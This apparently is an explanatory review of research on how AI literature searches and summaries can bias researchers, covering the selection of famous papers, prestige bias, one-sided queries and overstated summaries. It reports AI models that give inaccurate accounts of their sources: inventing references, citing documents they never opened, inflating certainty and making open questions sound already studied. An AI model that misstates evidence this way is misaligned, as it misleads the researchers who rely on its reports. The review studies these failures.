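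But even helpful suggestions make a person's judgement less independent. Schroeder and colleagues found that the LLM appeared more accurate when they graded it against labels people had chosen after seeing its suggestions than against labels from people who had worked alone. Similarly, a researcher who reads an AI summary before the paper may agree with the summary partly because she read it first, which would make her agreement weak evidence that the summary was right.

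*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested what happens when people make up their own minds first, using a pathology AI tool that was not a chatbot. Participants made an assessment, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, for example from 20% to 30% if the AI's estimate was 40%. They moved towards it whether this made their answer better or worse, and more strongly under time pressure.

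Moving halfway can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often gives a better answer than either alone, and the participants could not know in advance when the AI was wrong. But the result does show that people who form a judgement first do not always keep it.

The researchers studied in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) deferred to the AI much less. They labelled social media posts themselves, then saw an AI's labels. They changed about 16% of their own labels, and their final labels still differed from the AI's in about 52% of cases. Even if they made every change to match the AI, they adopted its label in only about a quarter of the cases where they had first disagreed. Many complained that the AI's labels were inconsistent, which probably made the labels easier to reject. A better model might have been more persuasive.

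People who see the AI's work first also describe themselves as in charge. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), researchers analysing interviews said they treated the AI's categories as a starting point and deleted those that misread the context. One rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the person interviewed was still committed to their work. This shows people can catch particular errors. But as Requarth argues, someone can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions than before. The researcher who deleted that category still had to consider whether the interview was about disengagement.

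Some research teams already take precautions against this. *TACT* (2026), which describes a system for analysing survey answers with several AI models, warns that researchers who read the AI's categories before the data may interpret the data through those categories. The *WhoSaidIt* team hid the model's labels until people had made their own initial judgements. Neither team measured how much difference the order made. Comparing the studies above doesn't settle the question either, because they involved different tasks, people and AI systems.

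### Reading the AI's list or summary first

In the earlier example, an AI returns ten papers on school phone bans, seven of them in favour. If the researcher picks three at random to read, there is an 82% chance that most of them will favour a ban, compared with 50% for an evenly split list. If the AI lists the seven first and she reads the top three, all three will favour a ban. Reading all ten would remove the effect of the order, but not the effect of the lopsided selection.

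The search experiments suggest that this would influence her most if she were new to the subject and had no firm opinion, which is often why people ask for a reading list. An expert would be more likely to notice that an important paper was missing. The effect should also be smaller than in most of the experiments, where researchers sorted the pages from one extreme to the other.

A summary could influence her even if she goes on to read every source. The closest evidence from search engines concerns featured snippets, the short answers that appear above the other results. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that people tended to adopt a snippet's position on debated topics such as school uniforms. They also took over its way of judging the question when they explained their views. (Other researchers have moved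 an AI summary up and down a results page to see whether its position matters.)

If the AI's summary judges phone bans by their effect on grades, then, she may read the studies mainly for what they found about grades and pay less attention to bullying or sleep. Checking the summary's numbers against the original papers wouldn't reveal this influence, because every number could be correct. If the summary also gives a figure for how much bans raise grades, anchoring should pull her own estimate closer to that figure than if she had read the studies first. The pull should be weaker than in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, because the studies give her much better evidence than the experiment's participants had about the United Nations. It would probably be strongest where the studies disagree and she has to settle on a reasonable overall estimate herself.

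## Which sources does an AI literature search favour?

The reading list in the phone-ban example could have become lopsided without anyone planning it. An AI literature search has several steps, and a preference at any of them can change which papers the user sees.

The sources also depend on whether the AI searches at all. A model can cite from memory, writing out references it learned in training. This is most reliable for papers that many other documents mention, and the model sometimes invents papers. Other tools search a database or the web when the user asks a question, so they can find obscure papers and very recent ones. Many chatbots can do both, and users can't always tell which method produced a reference.

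### From a question to a reading list

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a search tool, described in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, that first uses an LLM to turn the user's text into ten search queries, each from a different angle. The wording of these queries can favour one side. For example, if most of the queries about phone bans contain the word "distraction", studies of bullying or sleep may not come up.

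The tool then sends its queries to databases of papers, and can find only what those databases contain and what publishers let it read. In the weather-pattern test from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, the best of five AI tools found 42 of the 102 known articles, and all five together found 57. Some articles required a subscription, some websites blocked automated access, and one journal's older articles exist online only as scanned images. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

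One drug-development researcher interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) never relied on only one AI tool, for fear of missing studies. In the weather test, using all five tools added 15 articles to the best tool's 42, but logging in through a university library added 40. Users may not realise they need to do either. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls missing sources a "completely silent bias", because researchers cannot judge papers they don't know about.

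Sahu and colleagues' tool next looks up the references of the papers it has found, then the references of those references. This turns up papers that the original keyword queries missed, but it works best for papers that others have already cited. A new study that no one has cited yet can only be found through the original queries.

By now the tool may have thousands of candidates, so it reranks them by how relevant they seem. Sahu and colleagues' rerankers compared the user's text with each candidate's title and abstract. Other tools may also use the journal or citation count, which gives well-known papers another advantage.

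Finally, the tool selects some papers to read and decides whether to search again. What it reads first can affect what it searches for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent the same documents on 36 debatable claims in two orders, one with the supporting documents ranked first and the other with the opposing documents first. Each pair of runs started with the same query, but by the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of pairs.

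Xiao and colleagues also scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. On 200 medical questions, where the agents read four studies each, the difference was 0.24. Search engines rarely sort results by side, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. But the order of results evidently affects AI agents as well as voters, and someone who reads only the agent's report won't see the documents it skipped.

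### A preference for famous papers

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields, without letting them search. The real papers they named had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields generally. Between 77% and 92% were free to read, compared with roughly half of all papers. Naser could not confirm that the other references existed. They made up 11% to 57% of each model's total, though most closely resembled real papers.

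The citation counts probably exaggerate the models' own tendency to favour highly cited papers, because the prompts were requests for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work. A person would also answer such a request with famous papers.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers about language technology, removed one citing sentence at a time, and asked six models to write the missing sentence and name the works it should cite. The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen for the same purpose. The gap was largest when the models cited work to support a claim. It was much smaller when they disagreed with earlier work or contrasted it with the paper's own approach, and in those cases two of the models chose less-cited papers than people did.

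The models also disagreed with earlier work less often than the human authors did. In one paper, the human authors cited research showing that LLMs fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking. Given only the surrounding text, GPT-5.1 filled the gap by citing a paper suggesting that LLMs may have acquired this ability. Overall, the models replaced a critical sentence with a supportive one in 12.5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, and did the reverse in 4% to 8%.

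In a sample where a third of the human citations were critical, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were, with or without web search. Liu and colleagues did not report whether searching reduced the model's preference for famous papers. It might, because the tools in the weather test found recent articles most easily, while the models citing from memory chose older work than people did.

A preference for famous papers would affect a reader's conclusions only if famous papers tended to reach different conclusions from the rest. There is some reason to think they do. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the papers that people cited to disagree or draw a contrast were more recent and averaged 322 citations, compared with 583 for those they cited in support. The first group includes rival methods as well as contradictory findings. For example, an early study that found large benefits from phone bans might have hundreds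 of citations, while later studies that failed to find them have only a few. A tool that favours famous papers would then make bans look more effective than they are.

### Do models choose papers for their prestige?

An AI search may also favour famous papers because they are better or more relevant. To separate content from prestige, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, kept each paper's title and abstract the same and changed only the details that signal prestige. These were the journal or conference, the number of citations, and the authors' institutions and publication records. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten papers to choose from, and asked for the best paper for each question.

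With the true details, the models chose a paper from the most prestigious group 52% of the time, although that group made up 30% of the options. The researchers then swapped the details of prestigious and obscure papers. After the swap, the models chose the originally prestigious papers only 32.5% of the time, so the content of those papers alone cannot explain their earlier success.

Overall, 39.2% of the models' choices changed after the swap. For the three leading commercial models in the experiment, the figure was 22% to 27%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

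Prestige also had less effect in another version of the experiment, where the researchers gave middling papers an impressive record and left the others unchanged. The models chose these papers only about 6% more often than chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Newer versions of both models now exist and may behave differently. The models in the experiment could name only one paper, whereas a tool that returns ten might also include obscure ones further down the list.

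When the researchers firmly told the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstracts, the share of choices that changed after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A user who checks the explanation for this bias could therefore easily miss it.

### Can an AI search show people more?

Most of these studies compare AI tools with people, who don't choose their sources neutrally either. Sahu and colleagues tested how many of the references in 250 computer science papers their tool could find. Plain keyword searches never found more than about 15% of them, even in lists of 100,000 results. The full tool found over 80% within its first 10,000 results, and they describe the improvement as roughly tenfold.

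Nobody will read 10,000 papers, though, and the best version's first 20 results included only about three of a paper's references, or roughly 10%. The tool also had each paper's full text, without the references, which is much more information than a typical question contains.

The tool may have chosen well even if its choices overlap little with the authors' references. Sahu and colleagues had another LLM rate each paper's relevance to the subject. It rated 86% to 88% of the choices from the two best versions of the tool as at least moderately relevant, but only 51% of the authors' references. This comparison is unfair to the authors, because researchers also have to cite the software and standard methods they used, which have little to do with their subject.

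Part of the difference also arises because researchers cite people they know. About 5% of the references chosen by humans shared an author with the paper citing them, compared with about 2% of those chosen by the tool's best versions. Liu and colleagues found that people cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while the models chose such work less than 2% of the time. An AI search could therefore show a researcher good work by people she doesn't know.

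This would fit with *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which found that scientists who started using LLMs cited more varied work. But that study identified LLM users from the wording of their manuscripts, so it doesn't show whether they used AI to search.

### One-sided questions

Users can also get one-sided results because of how they phrase their question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, they asked people to write a search term for learning about caffeine, nuclear energy, bitcoin and other topics. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms favoured one side. The terms tended to match what people already believed, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had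 chosen their term to confirm a belief.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposing terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a follow-up, people who saw identical results under different search terms ended up with similar beliefs, so the difference seems to have come from the results rather than the terms themselves.

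ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions had a similar effect. The gap in beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy was about half a standard deviation, even though the answers also mentioned the opposing view.

The effect is smaller when people choose their own search terms. In a study of 751 people, half searched for information about caffeine using their own terms and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who used their own terms, and 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. People's own terms therefore helped to preserve their existing beliefs, but most of the persistence had other causes.

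A researcher who asks an AI for "evidence that phones harm learning" will probably get some. A tool that expands her request into ten queries could repeat the request's slant in all of them, or it could correct for it. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some received a narrow answer, and others an answer that covered several perspectives. Those who got the broader answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing, and found their answer just as useful and relevant as the others found theirs.

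Searching again seems less effective. In a smaller study of 130 people, those who searched twice held on to their initial beliefs at least as much as those who searched once.

### Pages written for AI tools

Other people can also publish pages that mislead an AI search. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 a Swedish team made up a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. The supposed lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot was treating the disease as real and the AI search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word*. The medical journal Cureus later published an article that also described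 the disease as real, and retracted it in March 2026. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suspects that some researchers are letting AI pick references that they never read. Website owners also try to make genuine pages more visible to AI tools. Jinadu and colleagues mention one experiment in which changes such as adding statistics and quotations made pages up to 40% more visible in AI answers, and a later one in which such methods were largely ineffective.

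### Do researchers reach different conclusions?

No study appears to have measured whether researchers reach different conclusions after reading what an AI selected for them. Leung and Urminsky measured people's beliefs just after they had looked up a topic such as caffeine, but most were ordinary internet users. Xiao and colleagues measured which side the selected evidence favoured, but only for AI agents.

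Studies of how researchers use these tools have looked at trust instead. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers thought aloud while using AI and judged the tools largely by comparing their output with their own professional experience. That experience is unlikely to alert them to a missing paper they have never heard of, and those are mostly the papers that a tool favouring famous work will leave out.

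## How do AI summaries differ from their sources?

Every summary differs from its source because it has to leave things out. The differences become a problem when most of them favour the same side, or when they lead a careful reader to a conclusion that the source doesn't support.

Researchers have measured four kinds of text shift in what AI tools write about their sources. These examples are invented:

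| Text shift | Source | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualification | "In 12 schools in one city, weaker pupils' grades rose after the ban." | "Phone bans raise grades." |
| Changed tone | "Teachers could enforce the ban, but it cost them a lot of lesson time." | "Teachers enforced the ban successfully, with some loss of lesson time." |
| Uneven coverage | "Bullying fell in the first term, then returned to its old level." | "Bullying fell after the ban." |
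| Misstated novelty | "Earlier studies looked at grades and bullying, but not at friendships." | "Earlier studies have largely covered how bans affect pupils' social lives." |

A reader who checked the source might not notice the problem, because for each of the top three summaries, the source has a sentence that seems to support it.

### Lost qualifications

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the source texts. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles, so the models were usually summarising text that was already a summary.

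The researchers counted a text as generalised if its results included a generic, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation such as "schools should ban phones". A generic is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most" to limit it. The present tense counted because "bans raise grades" describes schools in general, while "bans raised grades" describes the schools in a study.

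One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. With other prompts, generalised conclusions were up to 73 percentage points more common in these three models' summaries than in the abstracts. The difference was much smaller for Claude models, between −1 and 20 points, and was not significant. The newer models rarely narrowed a broad claim.

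Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch, so the researchers could also compare three of the models with people. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have. These experts were specialists writing for other specialists, though, and a university press office might have done worse.

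When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have encouraged it, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it. They did not test this explanation. They also tried only one such instruction, so other wordings might work better.

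### Doesn't every summary have to generalise?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat ordinary interpretation as error. People read a summary to find out what a result means, and explaining that takes some generalising. Abstracts in elite medical journals are deliberately cautious, so almost any attempt to explain one will go beyond its wording. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely summaries follow a text but did not establish whether the summaries would mislead anyone.

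The objection has some merit, because the definition does not distinguish small changes from large ones. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense counts as a broader generalisation, but it would probably mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but did not check which ones were.

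However, the experts at NEJM Journal Watch also wrote summaries, and they explained the results to doctors while generalising far less often. Grawitch considers this standard too narrow because it comes from one kind of summary, written by experts for clinicians. But a researcher who plans to draw her own conclusion from a summary needs one that is just as restrained, because she can't tell which generalisations the evidence supports without going back to the paper.

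The wording also affects how widely people think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate 18 research conclusions on a five-point scale, from applying only to the people studied to applying to everyone. Each person saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones. Some of this difference may reflect how broad the sentence sounded rather than how broadly people believed the finding applied.

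People also disagreed about how broadly a generic applies. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. A scientist could therefore approve the sentence "phone bans raise grades" in an AI summary, taking it to mean "in schools like these", and pass it on to readers who take it to mean nearly all schools.

ChatGPT-5 rated generics, such as "XYZ is an effective treatment", as applying even more widely than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a typical positive result, 64% of people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's.

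### Do newer models keep the qualifications?

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. In an informal test on a single paper, Grawitch later tried their prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Two larger studies from 2026 found that newer models still overstate their sources. They used different measures, so they don't show whether the problem has shrunk.

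Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, most of them small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rewrite single sentences. Unlike summarizing, this task didn't require the models to leave anything out. Another model judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 38% to 64% of the sentences changed in certainty, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One paraphrase presented a lung disease as the explanation for what an X-ray showed, although the radiologist had listed it as one of several possible explanations.

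When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical text, it had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Someone who has an AI summarise a paper, shorten the summary and then polish the result also puts the paper's claims through several rewrites.

Many of these changes must have been subtle, because the people who judged a sample of the sentence pairs often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain. The model's judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical person's were. People also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that news stories and other media exaggerate around 30% of them.

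The other study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), looked at reports based on many sources. It uses "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that is more decisive than the evidence behind it. For example, an agent might read one study in which a phone ban raised grades and another in which a different ban reduced bullying, then conclude that phone bans do both, although no study had measured both.

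To detect smoothing, the researchers extracted each report's main conclusions. One LLM searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A third LLM weighed the evidence and scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more.

On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a person who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

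The agents often cited documents they hadn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna mostly worked from search-result excerpts of around 600 characters, which are unlikely to include a study's limitations. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions achieved nearly as much alone. A model has to see a study's qualifications to include them, and even then it may leave them out unless the user asks for them.

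### What a model misses if it reads only the abstract

Many papers are behind a paywall, so an AI tool may have access only to their abstracts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether reading only abstracts could make findings seem more certain. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 34,000 full articles from eight journals. He asked it to identify each article's main result and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, the discussion section and the conclusion claimed it. He then analysed the roughly 14,000 articles that received all three ratings.

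In six of the eight journals, the model rated claims weakest in the discussion section, where researchers usually interpret their results at length. In the humanities and social science journals, the strength of claims differed little between sections. A tool that relies on abstracts could therefore report findings too confidently in many fields, even if it summarises every abstract faithfully.

This complicates Grawitch's argument, which depends on abstracts being more cautious than discussions. Both could be partly right, because a discussion can speculate widely about what a result might mean while being careful about the result itself. Thelwall also used journals from a single publisher, MDPI, rather than the elite medical journals that Peters and Chin-Yee used.

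Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how an LLM reads the sections. The model received the whole article each time and never wrote a summary, so his result only suggests why summaries based on abstracts might be overconfident. An experiment would still have to compare them with summaries based on full texts.

### Tone and coverage

A summary can keep every qualification in its source and still sound more favourable, or focus on one part of it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues measured both effects in summaries of news interviews and Amazon product reviews (*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, 2025). An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes the method.

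GPT-4o mini labeled the tone of each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from their source's.

They measured coverage by cutting each source into three equal parts and using a program to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. A summary counted as favouring the opening if its score for the opening was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle.

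Suppose a head teacher gives an interview about her school's phone ban. She begins by praising the calmer corridors, then describes arguments over confiscated phones, and ends by saying it is too early to judge. The interview gets the label "neutral". An AI summary that dwells on the corridors gets the label "positive", so it counts as a change of tone. If its similarity is 0.87 to the opening and 0.80 to the middle, the difference is

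0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07

and the summary also counts as favouring the opening. If its similarity to the middle were 0.83, the difference would be only 0.04 and the summary would not count.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that, averaged across six models, AI summaries changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases and favoured its opening in 10.12%. People were also more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review. The models were small or old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B), so the percentages may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

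Both measures are also rough. A change from positive to neutral counts as much as a change from positive to negative, though the second would mislead readers far more. The coverage score excludes the final third of the source, so it would not change if a summary omitted the head teacher's remark that it is too early to judge. Some openings also deserve more attention because they state the main point. The measures are most useful for comparing models on the same texts, because these weaknesses then affect every model.

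### Making new research sound old

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that leading models often exaggerate what earlier studies covered, even when they can identify the question as open. Suppose the phone-ban researcher wants to study how bans affect friendships, and asks an AI whether anyone has already done so. If the answer exaggerates what earlier studies covered, she may drop a good idea.

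Zyskind took 40 questions from highly rated papers recently accepted by a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and he kept them out of the search results. Peer reviewers had accepted the papers as new work, which is good but not conclusive evidence that nobody had already answered the questions.

Six models received each question in two separate chats. In the first, a user about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In the second, the model had to answer yes or no, using the papers it had found in the first chat. Two other AI models then sorted the answers from the first chat into "studied", "open" and "hedged". The hedged group included answers that called a question partly studied, and answers that called it open but said earlier work had covered most of it.

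| Model | Judged unstudied when asked for yes or no | Said so plainly in the ordinary answer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One question was whether an earlier study had tested if a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When it had to choose yes or no, it answered no and put the probability that such a study existed at 30%. The paper it had cited dealt with other privacy settings and used a much longer record of each person's decisions.

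Hedging can be reasonable, because most new studies are closely related to earlier ones that a good adviser would mention. The models rarely said outright that a question had already been answered, so the 8% for GPT-6 Astra does not mean that it said this about the other 92%.

But the models also exaggerated how closely the papers they cited matched the question. In 43 cases, they described a paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one main respect. GPT-6 Astra checked these descriptions separately, without seeing the answers, and found that 34 were wrong. When the models that wrote those 34 descriptions checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the descriptions.

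The models didn't have this problem with questions that someone had already answered. When given the paper with the answer, they plainly reported the earlier study 88% to 100% of the time. Hedging seems to depend partly on being given a similar paper. In another test with open questions, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%.

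Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and found that models with higher scores on a general capability index had larger gaps (a correlation of 0.81). This is partly arithmetic, because a weak model that mistakes open questions for studied ones can't have a large gap. But the more capable models were also less likely to say plainly that a question was open (a correlation of −0.75). Better models alone may therefore not solve this problem.

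Zyskind corrected this by replacing the model's freely written answer with a fixed template. The template states the model's yes-or-no judgement, then uses the model's separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered. This raised the rate at which GPT-6 Astra plainly reported open questions from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to begin with their judgement raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied. The template can't correct a wrong judgement.

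Changing the question can also help. On a different set of open questions, GPT-6 Astra's plain reporting rose from 3% to 80% when the user asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they found. The wording "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps of those Zyskind tried.

Most of the questions were about machine learning, and nobody tested how real researchers would react to the answers. Zyskind used AI models as stand-in readers, and only one of 240 answers led them to recommend dropping a project. When an answer did not plainly call the question open, the AI readers advised the researcher to explain what was new 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. One pair of AI readers gave this advice less often after reading the corrected answers, but the corrections made little overall difference to the other pair.

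## Do people who read AI summaries reach different conclusions?

Researchers have also tested whether the way a summary presents its subject affects what its readers conclude.

### Can an accurate account change opinions?

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,912 Americans. Everyone read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded university courses on the history and cultures of students of colour.

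One group read text from Wikipedia, and the other three read accounts by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. For one of these three groups, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher, so any slant came from its default lean. For the other two, they gave the model an instructed lean by supplying it with liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the AI accounts were factually accurate but framed the events differently.

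After each account, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools and universities should use their curricula to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
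| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default account therefore moved opinion about as far as the deliberately conservative one, and half as far as the deliberately liberal one. All three effects are small. A gap of 0.1 points would appear if one reader in ten answered one point further to the left and the rest did not change. Shu and colleagues describe this gap as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, mainly because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5.

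Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, just after people had read each account.

The default effect is also the least certain of the three. When the researchers looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default account had no significant effect on any of them. The groups may have been too small. If they were equal in size, only about 160 people in each would have read a given account, too few to detect a gap of 0.1 points reliably. But a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence that the account had no effect in each group. The account could hardly affect readers overall without affecting at least one group, so one of these results is probably misleading, and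 a larger experiment could show which.

The liberal framing had a clearer effect, moving all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, and the Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect on liberals. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write from a conservative viewpoint may have conflicted with the model's default lean. If so, the conservative accounts may have been less persuasive.

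The Wikipedia articles used for comparison may have a political lean themselves. If Wikipedia's account of the strike leans conservative, GPT-4o's default account could be more neutral. The experiment had no group that gave opinions without reading anything, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o moved people to the left, Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both moved them in the same direction by different amounts.

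In a supplementary analysis, GPT-4o also tended to give liberal framings to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when it wasn't told to write as a historian. This makes it more plausible that the texts lean liberal by default, but the researchers didn't test those accounts on readers.

### Does it help to see the sources too?

People in the history experiment saw only one account of each event. A search engine usually shows its AI summary next to a list of sources, and seeing both sides in that list might protect people from a one-sided summary.

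*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this question with 2,004 American adults. Each person looked at a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

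About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the same headlines and snippets. The researchers had told GPT-4o to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

The summaries therefore added no information to the page, but they still changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who saw none (d = 0.25). Those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably (d = 0.27). People with and without a summary spent similar amounts of time on the page, so extra reading time doesn't explain these differences either.

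Repeating one side's points may have made them more memorable, or people may have relied on the summary because it was the easiest thing on the page to read. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation but didn't test it. They also didn't show anyone a summary by a human writer, so a one-sided paragraph from a journalist might have had the same effect.

Summaries at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than summaries in the middle, as would be expected if people anchor on what they read first. The difference was 0.15 points for summaries of benefits and 0.26 for summaries of harms, though only the difference for harms was significant by itself. These figures imply that a summary in the middle of the page still moved attitudes by about 0.3 points, so moving the summary further down would remove only part of its influence.

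Summaries of benefits had the most effect on people who said they knew little about the subject. This fits the experiments on search rankings, in which people new to a subject also changed their opinions the most. For summaries of harms, familiarity made little difference.

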